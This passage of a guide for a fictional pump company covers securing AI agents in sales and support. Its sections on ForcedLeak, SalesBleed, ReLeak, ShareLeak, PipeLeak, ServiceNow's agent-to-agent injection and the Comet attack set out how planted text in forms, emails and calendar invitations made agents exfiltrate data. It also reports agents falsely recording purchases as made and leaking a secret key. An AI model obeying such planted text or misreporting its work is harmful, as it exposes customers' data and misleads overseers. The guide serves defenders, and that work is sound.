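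At the last step, Salesforce had a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load content from and would normally block a stranger's server. But one of the listed domains had expired. The researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*, and the browser would then load content from a server they controlled. The entry was presumably correct when somebody added it but became dangerous when the registration lapsed, so a company that relies on such a list has to keep checking who owns each domain on it.

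Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the company took back control of the expired domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein, which stops agents from sending output to addresses that are not on an approved list. Administrators add each outside link they want agents to show. Hackread also passes on the advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, which was worth doing because a patch to the link filter doesn't remove text that has already been planted.

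The fix addressed the third condition but not the first, so the agent still read strangers' text and could still follow instructions in it. PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products for companies, points out that filtering links covers only one outbound channel, and that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as a person's approval.

### SalesBleed

A year later, on 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, a chain of three flaws in Agentforce that again used the same web form as the way in. Zenity had reported the flaws to Salesforce in June. The first flaw let an address get past Trusted URLs, the filter that was supposed to block it. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian account of the report, the filter mishandled some domain endings and some special character sequences. It could therefore miss text in the answer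 that the browser, which applied different rules, recognised as an address.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* adds that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which turns domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. Before a browser can fetch an image, it has to look up the domain name, and that lookup normally ends at a server the domain's owner has chosen. If the agent writes a deal size into the first part of the name, the owner can read it from the lookup, even if the image never loads or doesn't exist.

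The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity said they could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. Antipov notes that this was limited to records the employee was allowed to see, a limit that protects much less data when the employee is a sales director than when they are a junior salesperson. He also reports that Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content after the data had already been sent. An employee who saw this would probably conclude that the protection had worked and report nothing.

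The other two flaws involved Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. Slack automatically fetches the page behind a link to build a preview, so an agent that posted a link with customer data in its address leaked the data as soon as the message appeared. Agentforce also had a standard action for replying in a Slack thread, which it could use without asking anyone or showing clearly who had started it. An outsider who planted a lead could therefore make the company's own agent post phishing messages to its staff. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes real campaigns in which attackers phished through outside chat channels on workplace messaging platforms and used the platforms' genuine notifications for impersonation.

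Infosecurity Magazine reports that Salesforce fixed the link filter on 18 August, and Antipov says the fix was confirmed on 19 August, so the two accounts could both be right. Antipov adds that a check on 20 August found Slack messages correctly attributed, and that the whole chain was fixed by 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's confirmation by default. Neither account reports that anyone outside the research team used the method.

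Planted text that fails on the first reading can also work on a later one, because the record stays in the CRM and the agent reads it again whenever somebody asks about the lead. Suppose the instructions work one time in twenty and each reading is independent. After twenty readings, the chance that they have worked at least once is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The agent could well read a record that many times in a month if several salespeople ask about the lead.

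### Forms and emails in other products

The precedent for these attacks was EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Labs published in June 2025. A crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, send out data without the victim clicking anything. Many of the same weaknesses remained more than a year later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, used AI agents to generate and test malicious emails and found three new ways to get data out of Copilot.

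The three routes, which the team called ReLeak, are useful for anyone listing outbound channels. In the first, Microsoft's Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data. In the second, Copilot created a document containing a link, which Microsoft's own background software followed while processing the file. In the third, Copilot ran a short program in an area that was supposed to have no outside connection, and the researchers found a way around the restriction. None of the routes required the employee's browser to load the attacker's address, so a deployer that checks only what appears on the employee's screen would miss all three. Microsoft has patched them, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

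An attacker may not need a trick with links to get data out of a customer-service agent, because sending email is part of the agent's work. Zenity demonstrated this with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. It copied the design of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and that Microsoft's customers could use as a model. Any incoming email started the agent, which had access to customer data in Salesforce. One email with hidden instructions was enough to make it reply with that data. Zenity tested only its replica, not McKinsey's live system. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), on the site Office 365 for IT Pros, called Zenity's report "sobering reading", although the site says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports and often finds them overhyped.

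This demonstration is the closest to Tarnbeck. A filter on links would not have helped, because the agent was answering the sender, as it was built to do. Microsoft's remedy seems to have relied mainly on a classifier, a separate model that tries to recognise attack text before the agent acts on it. Sharbat (2025), who wrote up the research in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, did not regard the classifier as a general cure. A classifier has to recognise wordings that nobody has used before, and an attacker can keep rewriting the text until a version gets through.

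In April 2026 Capsule Security, a company that protects AI agents, published findings on two attacks. Both began with a form, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). In ShareLeak, text entered in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists, overrode a Copilot Studio agent's instructions and caused it to send data out. In PipeLeak, text entered in a public lead form did the same to an Agentforce agent. The agent emailed lead data to the attacker, and Capsule found no cap on how much it would send, according to Claw Times, which summarises other outlets' reporting.

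Both companies issued fixes, and Salesforce made human confirmation the default for email actions. That closes the channel as long as the person reads each email carefully. At Tarnbeck, someone would have to read every reply. If Tarnbeck turned confirmation off to save that time, its agent could send emails without review, through the same kind of channel that Capsule used.

### A ticket that recruits other agents

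Each attack so far has involved one agent and its own permissions. Some platforms also let agents call on each other, so you can't judge how much harm a text can do from the permissions of the agent that reads it. AppOmni demonstrated this in November 2025 on ServiceNow, the platform in the BodySnatcher case. Unlike BodySnatcher, this attack did not require impersonating anyone.

ServiceNow's agents can discover other agents and hand them work. In the demonstration, an attacker writes instructions in a ticket field that an agent will later read. An employee then gives that agent a harmless job, such as categorizing the ticket. The agent has little access of its own, but after reading the instructions, it finds another agent that can read or change records and has it carry them out. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the planted text reaches the powerful agent through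 a weaker one. The Hacker News lists the possible results as copying company data, altering records and gaining higher privileges.

The agents normally run with the permissions of the employee who started the job. If an administrator asks for the ticket to be sorted, the second agent follows the attacker's instructions with an administrator's rights, though the attacker may have almost no rights in the system. Data can also leave without an email, because the second agent can copy a confidential record into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker can read it.

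AppOmni found that this worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. It worked because the platform, by default, put agents into the same team and let them discover each other. Aaron Costello of AppOmni said that it "isn't a bug in the AI", since the agents behaved as the default settings specified. ServiceNow regarded the behaviour as intended. It revised its documentation to explain the settings more clearly, but left customers to change them.

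ServiceNow's view has some merit. A customer that buys agents that work together presumably wants them to find each other, and no patch could prevent that without removing the feature. But the default applies at every company where nobody has checked the setting. AppOmni advises customers to supervise the execution of powerful agents, turn off the option that lets agents override that supervision, and keep agents with different duties in separate teams. An agent's row in the inventory should therefore also list the other agents it can call and what those agents can do.

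An employee may well have written such a ticket. Employees can be outsiders to particular records, as a warehouse worker is to salary data they have no right to see. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) describes an early example, in which PromptArmor found that planted text could be used to extract data from private channels through Slack's own AI assistant. Slack patched the flaw. The trace should therefore also include internal messages wherever the agent has access to more data than the people who write to it.

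### Research demonstrations and known thefts

The attacks described above are researchers' demonstrations. Salesforce and Microsoft patched most of the flaws, which is good evidence that they were real but not that criminals exploited them. Severity scores, such as ForcedLeak's 9.4 out of 10, rate how bad an attack could be, not how often attacks happen. Noma, Zenity, Capsule, AppOmni and Cato all sell security products, so they had reason to pick configurations in which the attacks would work.

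Secondary accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, says the vulnerabilities Capsule found were "exploited in practice". But an AI system wrote the entry's text, and the other accounts describe only what Capsule's researchers did.

Most confirmed thefts of customer records have used simpler methods. The Drift thieves used stolen tokens. *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who used a single server to pull records from badly configured guest portals for over a year. In June 2026, an incident at Klue, another company whose software connects to the CRM, exposed Salesforce data from several cybersecurity firms (Underhill, 2026, *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms*).

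On 21 September 2026, attackers used an AI agent to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit whose mostly volunteer researchers warn companies about security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent exploited two previously unknown flaws in the institute's support-ticket software, Zammad, to run its own code and take full control of the server within seconds. The attack did not rely on misleading text in a ticket, and a help desk running the same software without an AI agent would have been just as exposed.

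These cases suggest that thieves have so far had easier options than prompt injection, but they don't rule out that some have used it. Such a theft could be hard to notice, because the agent queries the CRM through a valid account and the planted lead looks like the junk that public forms collect. An investigator would have to connect an odd enquiry from March with a strange image request in April. Tarnbeck should probably assume that the attack works and that its frequency is unknown, which is reason enough to find out where its own agent is exposed.

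### Following the quote form at Tarnbeck

The trace begins with one field, and the comment box is the natural choice because it accepts free text from anyone. For each place the text comes to rest, Tarnbeck asks which run of the agent will read it there, what that run can reach, and what could leave or change as a result. The answers might look like this (the details are again invented):

| Where the text comes to rest | Who or what reads it next | What the reader can reach | What could leave or change |
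|---|---|---|---|
| Comment field of the new lead | The run that answers the lead, within minutes | Every CRM record, through the newsletter account | The reply, which goes to an address the stranger typed in; web searches; any CRM record |
| The agent's summary in the CRM | Later runs, when the same company writes again; salespeople | The same records, for the agent | Images or links that load when a salesperson opens the page |
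| The notes file | Every later run, whoever the customer is | The same records | Replies to customers who have nothing to do with the lead |
| Delivery address in the CRM | The order system, overnight | Orders and deliveries | Pumps could go to the wrong place |

Tarnbeck's agent starts work whenever someone submits the form, so an attacker could try one version of the planted text after another and read the replies. In ForcedLeak, the planted text took effect only when an employee asked the agent about the lead.

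The summary in the second row may include sentences that a stranger wrote in the comment box and the agent copied. A reader might take the summary for internal text because the CRM lists the agent as its author. Text from outsiders stays untrusted however many times the company's own software copies or shortens it. The notes file is a bigger risk, because one bad line in it can affect the answer to every later customer. Tarnbeck could have the harness record the source message for each note, so that an employee can find and delete every note that came from a particular lead.

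The other fields need the same treatment, even the short ones, because someone can type a sentence into the company name field. A phone field that accepts only digits and a few symbols can carry very little, and a 1,000-character limit on comments would leave an attacker less room than Salesforce's 42,000. Such limits make an attack harder but don't rule it out, because a short instruction can still work.

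Tarnbeck should then trace backwards, starting from each outbound channel and asking which text could influence it. This turns up routes that people often don't think of as sending data. Web search, which is already in the inventory, is one, because the search company sees every query and the owner of any result page the agent opens sees the address it requested. The CRM page is another if it loads images from outside. Domain lookups are a third, since an administrator who blocks unknown websites may still let the lookups through.

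Tarnbeck can check the table with a harmless test. It submits a lead with an invented word in the comment, and a week later searches for that word in the CRM, the notes file, the sent mail and the logs of web queries. If the word turns up somewhere the table doesn't mention, the table is incomplete. The test shows only where text travels, not whether the agent would obey an instruction in it.

The trace also shows that, for this form, Tarnbeck could remove one of the three conditions, the agent's access to private data. A company that has never bought a pump has no order history, and the run that answers its first enquiry needs the price list and hardly anything else from the CRM. The other two conditions have to stay. The agent must read the untrusted text in the quote form, and it needs at least one outbound channel because the reply has to go to the address the stranger supplied.

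## Deciding whether the agent should work through a web browser

When a new lead comes in, Tarnbeck's agent uses a search tool to look up the sender's company on the web. A dishonest sender may have written the page it finds. Tarnbeck could replace the search tool with a web browser, which would also let the agent file warranty claims on a manufacturer's old portal.

A browser agent runs in the same loop as other agents, but it observes a web page and acts by clicking or typing. If it reads the page as text, the software often numbers the buttons and fields so that the model can pick one by number. If it works from a screenshot, the model gives the position on the screen where the action should happen.

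Companies mostly choose a browser agent when a system has no programming interface. Tarnbeck faces this with warranty claims, because it can hardly persuade a manufacturer to build an interface for a single customer. Developers also promote browser agents for systems that have one. OpenAI, for example, lists updating customer records in a CRM among the uses of its GPT-6 Astra model. In the terminal-agent study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about as many tasks through a browser as through a command line, but at roughly three times the cost. The stronger objections to using a browser are about control rather than cost.

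### What a company gives up

When a salesperson logs in to a website, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with every later request to that site, so the salesperson doesn't have to enter the password again. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the salesperson's. In Tarnbeck's inventory, the credential column for such an agent would have to list every site where the salesperson is logged in, including any personal sites opened that morning.

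Limits are also harder to enforce in a browser. If the agent offers discounts through a tool, its request includes the operation and the amount, and the harness can reject anything above 10%. In a browser, the agent makes the same offer by typing two digits into a box and clicking "Save". A checker would have to understand the page to know that the box holds a discount. Tarnbeck could set the cap in the CRM itself, but it can't do that on a manufacturer's portal.

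The log has the same weakness. A tool call leaves a record such as "discount, 8%, dairy account", while a browser agent leaves a record of a click at some position on a page. Saved screenshots help an investigator reconstruct one case, but searching a year of them for every discount above 8% would be impractical.

Finally, web pages change. A redesign can move the button the agent expects, and a pop-up can appear between the screenshot and the click. Programming interfaces change too, but their owners usually announce the changes because other companies' software depends on the interfaces.

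### Why separating websites does not protect the agent

For decades, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. If a salesperson has the CRM open in one tab and a stranger's website in the next, the stranger's code can't read the customer records.

The policy restricts code that runs inside a page, but the agent works from outside, much as a person does. A person can read a customer's name in one tab and type it into another, and the browser allows this because it is designed on the assumption that the person meant to do it. If text on the stranger's page persuades the agent to do the same, the data moves from one site to the other without any script crossing between them. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the agent has been tricked into misusing the access that the user's logins give it.

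*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that their designs varied widely. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, four of the seven created ways around the same-origin policy, and the researchers carried out a trial attack on one. A buyer therefore has to ask how a particular product handles the problem, and may not get an answer. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reported similar flaws in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), but did not name the products it tested because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

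Trail of Bits recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. But many useful tasks require moving information between sites. A strict version of the policy would forbid Tarnbeck's lookup, which takes text from a stranger's website and puts a summary in the CRM. A workable version has to specify which sites a task needs and which way information may move between them.

### A calendar invitation in Comet

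Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed a family of flaws in Comet and similar browsers under the name PleaseFix. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that took files from the user's own computer:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation to a plausible job interview. Far below the visible details, the description contains more text, written for the agent.
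2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet reads the whole description. Part of the planted text imitates a button, so the agent treats it as one and opens the attacker's website in the background.
4. The website presents opening local files as a step in accepting the meeting. Browsers can display files stored on the computer, so the agent looks through the folders and opens one containing passwords.
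5. The agent loads an address on the attacker's server with the file's contents written into it.

In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning after the data had left, and in another, which ran in the background, it displayed none. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", although the user has to ask Comet to deal with the invitation.

An ordinary browser can open the same files, but only when a person tells it to. Comet's agent could open them without breaking into anything if it decided the task required that, and the planted text gave it a reason to.

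Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity reproduced it and rated it critical. Perplexity changed the browser's code to block the agent from opening local file addresses. The user can still open them, but instructions on a web page can't override the block. The first patch came on 23 January 2026, but Zenity found within four days that a variant of the file address still worked. Zenity confirmed the second patch on 13 February, nearly four months after its report. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, which Zenity regards as a softer protection.

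The block covers files on the computer but not accounts open in the browser. In a companion report, Zenity Labs got Comet to open a user's online vault at 1Password, a password manager, reveal the stored passwords and send them to the attacker. The user had already unlocked the vault. The Decoder reports that Perplexity and 1Password shipped fixes, but some are optional, so the default settings remained vulnerable.

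Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes five coding assistants whose makers had loosened the rules of their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview a programmer's work. In three of them, a malicious file in a project could read the rest of the disk once the programmer clicked on it. Two of those three had no fix by 29 October 2026. Forever Security found the flaws, but Anthropic and Microsoft rejected its reports, saying that the programmer had already agreed to trust the project folder. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone agrees because the assistant is unusable otherwise.

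### How often injection works against browser agents

The most detailed recent measurements are in Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. The browser test has 129 simulated environments, and in each one the agent is certain to encounter an attack by a professional tester. The attacker gets ten attempts per environment, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal.

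Without added safeguards and with extended thinking on, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The successful attacks on Opus 5 all came from 11 of the 129 environments, where more than 40% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who finds a wording that works can probably use it again.

Anthropic then repeated the test with auto mode, which checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. No attempt against Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this result but also cites OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successes is a good result, but if the environments were a random sample of possible attacks, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence).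 The result also applies only to Opus 5 with both safeguards in place, so a deployer that builds its own browser agent on the model needs to find out whether its harness includes them.

A more capable model still needs safeguards. Mythos 5, a highly capable Anthropic model, failed in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, while Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93%. In coding environments, Mythos 5 failed in 0.45%, so a model's score in one kind of work is a poor predictor of its score in another.

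Anthropic describes its tests as generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection if they try repeatedly. This is only partly true for a product anyone can install, because attackers can practice on their own accounts. Zenity refined its calendar invitation this way as often as it liked, and points out that an attacker could then send the finished version to a victim once. Tarnbeck's private harness would be harder for an attacker to copy.

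Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Anthropic's card includes a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan with government institutes and several developers, but it covers coding, tool use and screen control rather than browsers alone. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison, so a customer would want to see someone else repeat it. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, to bypass their guardrails and leak login details.

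Progress has nevertheless been fast. In a screen-control test published in February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Five months later, attackers given 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios breached Opus 5 in one scenario. Older browser figures can mislead because testing methods have differed. An automated attacker produced the 8.0% rate that Anthropic once published for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, while professional testers produced the 31.5% rate for the newer Opus 4.8, so the lower figure doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was safer.

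### How much of a task the agent finishes

An agent can get the job wrong even when nobody attacks it. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks across desktop programs and 31 imitation websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expenses claim on an old portal. It must follow a written guide, match receipts in an inbox to bank charges, find an employee number in an earlier report and react to an email that arrives halfway through.

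Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to add them up. If task $i$ earns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and there are $N$ tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, defines them as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ equals 1 if the agent earned full credit on the task and 0 otherwise. Suppose a warranty claim has 20 equal checkpoints and the agent completes all of them except the last, which is to press "Submit". The manufacturer never receives the claim, but the agent still earns 95% of the task's credit in the partial score and none in the binary score.

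| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | June 2026, run by the benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June 2026, run by the benchmark's authors |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | — | Run by OpenAI on tasks that need no internet connection |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Run by Simular, which helped write the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Run by Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |

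The developers themselves reported the results in the last three rows. Steel, which keeps a leaderboard, warns that Anthropic's changes make its result hard to compare with the official ones. Scores have clearly risen since June, but by how much is uncertain. OpenAI leads with Astra's partial score of 72.6%. An agent with a partial score of this size can still fully complete under 30% of tasks, as the row for Simular's agent shows.

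Agents are much less likely to finish long tasks than short ones. In the June runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model tested there finished any that take more than 163 minutes. Tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the benchmark's current version. A company lookup is closer to the OSWorld tasks, while a warranty claim with receipts and serial numbers is closer to the long tasks in the June runs.

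The agents failed mainly because they forgot conditions they had been given, overlooked messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or finished without checking, rather than because they clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some also did damage while making progress. One published a programming project that still contained a secret key, and another filled the computer's disk with a download even though it had noticed how little space was left.

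### Blocking AI browsers or managing them

Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* reports that some researchers see serious security problems in these products and think they are not ready for ordinary use. Zenity Labs advises organisations to treat such browsers as untrusted and to minimise what they can reach, because logging in to an account inside one lets the agent act as the user. Nearly every useful site at work requires a login, so following this advice strictly would almost amount to blocking the browsers.

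An agent working in an employee's own browser is exposed to the extensions (small add-ons) installed there, as well as to web pages. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and other browsers. A company that has never tracked its employees' extensions would be giving every one of those extensions a possible route to the agent.

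One argument for managed use is that people will use the tools anyway. *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*, an article in the Italian trade publication Cyber Security 360, cites a measurement by the internet company Akamai that almost half of companies' AI use bypasses security controls, much of it through browser extensions. A ban may therefore lead employees to run agents in browsers the company can't monitor. Google, which sells a managed version of Chrome, argues that the browser already holds the employee's work identity and is the natural place to supervise an agent.

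Google's design has a second model check each proposed action against the user's stated goal. This model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text planted in the page can't reach it directly. The browser also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, asks a person before the agent completes a purchase or signs a contract, and marks in its history which pages the agent visited. These controls address several of the complaints about sessions and logs. Google concedes in the same material that nobody has solved indirect prompt injection.

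A company like Tarnbeck should block agents by default in employees' everyday browsers and allow exceptions for named tasks in a browser it manages. Employees lose little from the ban when the agent can use a programming interface instead. For tasks without one, a managed exception is safer than leaving staff to find their own workarounds.

### Choosing the interface for the company lookup

Such an exception needs an isolated profile: a separate browser with its own cookies and no extensions, on a machine that holds no employee's files. Tarnbeck would list the sites the agent may open and enforce the list in the browser or network settings, where the model can't change it. A list like this would have stopped the Comet attack at the third step, because the browser would have refused to open the attacker's website.

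| | Programming interface | Browser in an isolated profile with listed sites | Employee's own browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts within reach | The one the credential opens | Those the company set up for this job | Every site where the employee is logged in |
| Possible actions | The operations the company wrote tools for | Whatever the listed sites allow that account | Whatever the employee can do online |
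| What the log shows | Named operations with amounts | Pages and clicks, all by the agent | Pages and clicks, often mixed with the employee's |
| Suitable work | Frequent, repetitive operations | Portals with no other way in | Occasional tasks that the employee watches |

The lookup can't safely use the employee's own browser, because it runs 600 times a day with nobody watching. An isolated profile would be safer, but Tarnbeck can't list the sites in advance, because each new lead may come from a company it doesn't know. The browser would also be expensive. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, by Browser Use, which makes software for browser agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites for $580.87, or $5.81 per task attempted. At that price, 600 lookups would cost about $3,500 a day. A lookup is simpler than most of those tasks and should cost less,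 but still far more than it is worth to Tarnbeck.

Tarnbeck should therefore do the lookup through a programming interface, using a narrower tool than its current open web search. The harness would take the domain from the sender's email address, fetch the text of that company's front page without cookies and return it to the agent. The model never writes the web address, so an attacker can't use planted text to make the lookup send customer data out. Some websites return almost nothing to a request this simple, and senders with free email accounts have no company domain. In those cases the agent can answer without the lookup, because the price of four pumps doesn't depend on it.

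The narrower tool reduces only what a misled agent can do through the lookup. The page's text is still untrusted, so the agent's other tools need limits too.

The warranty portal, by contrast, has no programming interface, and the list of allowed sites needs only one entry, so an isolated browser suits it. The agent should use an account that can only file claims. Before building this, Tarnbeck should ask the manufacturer whether it allows automated visits. Given the completion rates on long tasks, an employee should also check each claim before the agent submits it.

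## Measuring whether the agent does sales and support work correctly

Most people who write to Tarnbeck are honest customers, and the agent can still fail them. It may save a new phone number under the wrong account, or promise a returns policy that Tarnbeck doesn't have. It may offer 10% off to a customer who had already accepted the full price, which is within its limit but gives money away. It may also confuse two dairies with similar names and send one the other's order history. (Granting a discount without the required approval is a breach of workflow rules and needs a different kind of test.)

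None of these failures stops the agent or produces an error message, so Tarnbeck has to look for them.

### How a wrong record spreads

Suppose the dairy asks whether its warranty covers worn seals. It doesn't, but the agent replies that the warranty covers seals for two years and saves a summary of its reply on the dairy's CRM page. A month later, a support employee reads the summary and approves a free repair. When the dairy writes again, the agent reads the same page and repeats the false claim. The invented policy now appears in two emails, a support case and a repair order, and a new employee who checks them will find they all agree.

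Staff treat CRM records as fact because the CRM exists to save them from asking the same question twice. A wrong record therefore misleads everyone who relies on it until somebody corrects it, not just one customer, as a wrong email would.

If each of the agent's 3 errors a day leaves a wrong record, and a wrong record lasts 60 days on average, the CRM will eventually hold about 180 wrong records at any time (3 × 60). If staff or agents consult each wrong record twice a month, about 12 decisions a day will be based on false information. Halving either the error rate or the time it takes to correct a record would halve both figures.

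Agents can also write false records about their own work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived in time, but anyone who trusted the agent's notes would have had no reason to check whether the items had been ordered.

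### CRMArena-Pro

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on sales and support work in Salesforce. The researchers, who all work for Salesforce, filled two systems with invented records, one for a company that sells to other businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. When professionals tried the systems, 66.7% rated the first as realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% did so for the second.

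The 19 task types cover looking up and calculating figures, finding answers in emails and call transcripts, following workflow rules and checking company policy. Each task came in two forms. In the single-turn form, the agent received the whole request at once. In the multi-turn form, another language model played the user and gave the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for whatever was missing.

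The study's headline success rates, about 58% in single-turn tasks and 35% in multi-turn ones, come from different companies. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 58.3% in single-turn tasks to 30.0% in multi-turn ones at the consumer company, and from 54.1% to 35.1% at the company selling to businesses. In 9 of the 20 Gemini failures the researchers examined, the agent had not collected all the information it needed. This matters for Tarnbeck, whose customers often send incomplete requests such as "four more of the same, please".

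The agents could search the records but had no tool for changing them. The test therefore measures wrong answers and leaves out wrong updates.

Other requests were for information the agent should not reveal, such as another customer's order details or unpublished pricing. In the single-turn tests at the company selling to businesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 0.4% of these requests. When the researchers added instructions to decline requests for sensitive information, refusals rose to 24.2%, but the success rate on two types of ordinary customer question fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The instructions probably also made the agent withhold harmless answers, though the study did not test this.

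The trade-off varied considerably between models. With the new instructions, GPT-4o mini refused 62.9% of the improper requests, and its accuracy on the ordinary questions didn't fall, though it was only 8.5% to begin with. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on the ordinary questions but refused just 1.7% of the improper requests. In multi-turn conversations, the instructions produced fewer refusals from most models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate dropped from 26.1% to 15.1%. Even the most cautious model refused less than two-thirds of the improper requests, so Tarnbeck can't rely on written instructions to keep customers' data apart.

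Salesforce points out that the study used generic agents without the context that a company's own data would provide. The objection is fair, but Salesforce sells a platform that supplies this context. The scores are also no longer current, because all nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Tests that repeat each task

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, so τ-bench (tau-bench) includes repeated attempts in its score. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning one item from an order. The agent must follow a written policy and use tools that read and change a database. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The score depends on the final state of the database, so an agent that confirms a refund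 it never made fails the task.

The measure of repeated success is called pass^k. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the chance that $k$ of those attempts, picked at random, all succeeded is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and pass^k is the average of this over all tasks. For example, if the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, there are 28 ways to pick two attempts and 15 of them contain only successes. The task contributes 15/28, or 54%, to pass^2. It contributes nothing to pass^8.

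A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming agents on business software, omits pass@k because that measure rewards eventual success after retries. Retries would do little to help Tarnbeck if the agent had already emailed the wrong price on its first attempt.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in early results, GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts.

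Sierra has since made the tests harder. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that the simulated customer in τ²-bench can also act, so the agent has to guide the customer through some steps. τ³-bench added voice calls and company documents, and corrected faults in the older tasks. Its banking section, τ-Banking, requires the agent to find the relevant rules among 698 documents before it changes an account. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) gives single-attempt scores of 25.5% for GPT-5.2 in March 2026 and 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty, since *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best models reached only about 40% even when researchers put the necessary documents in the instructions.

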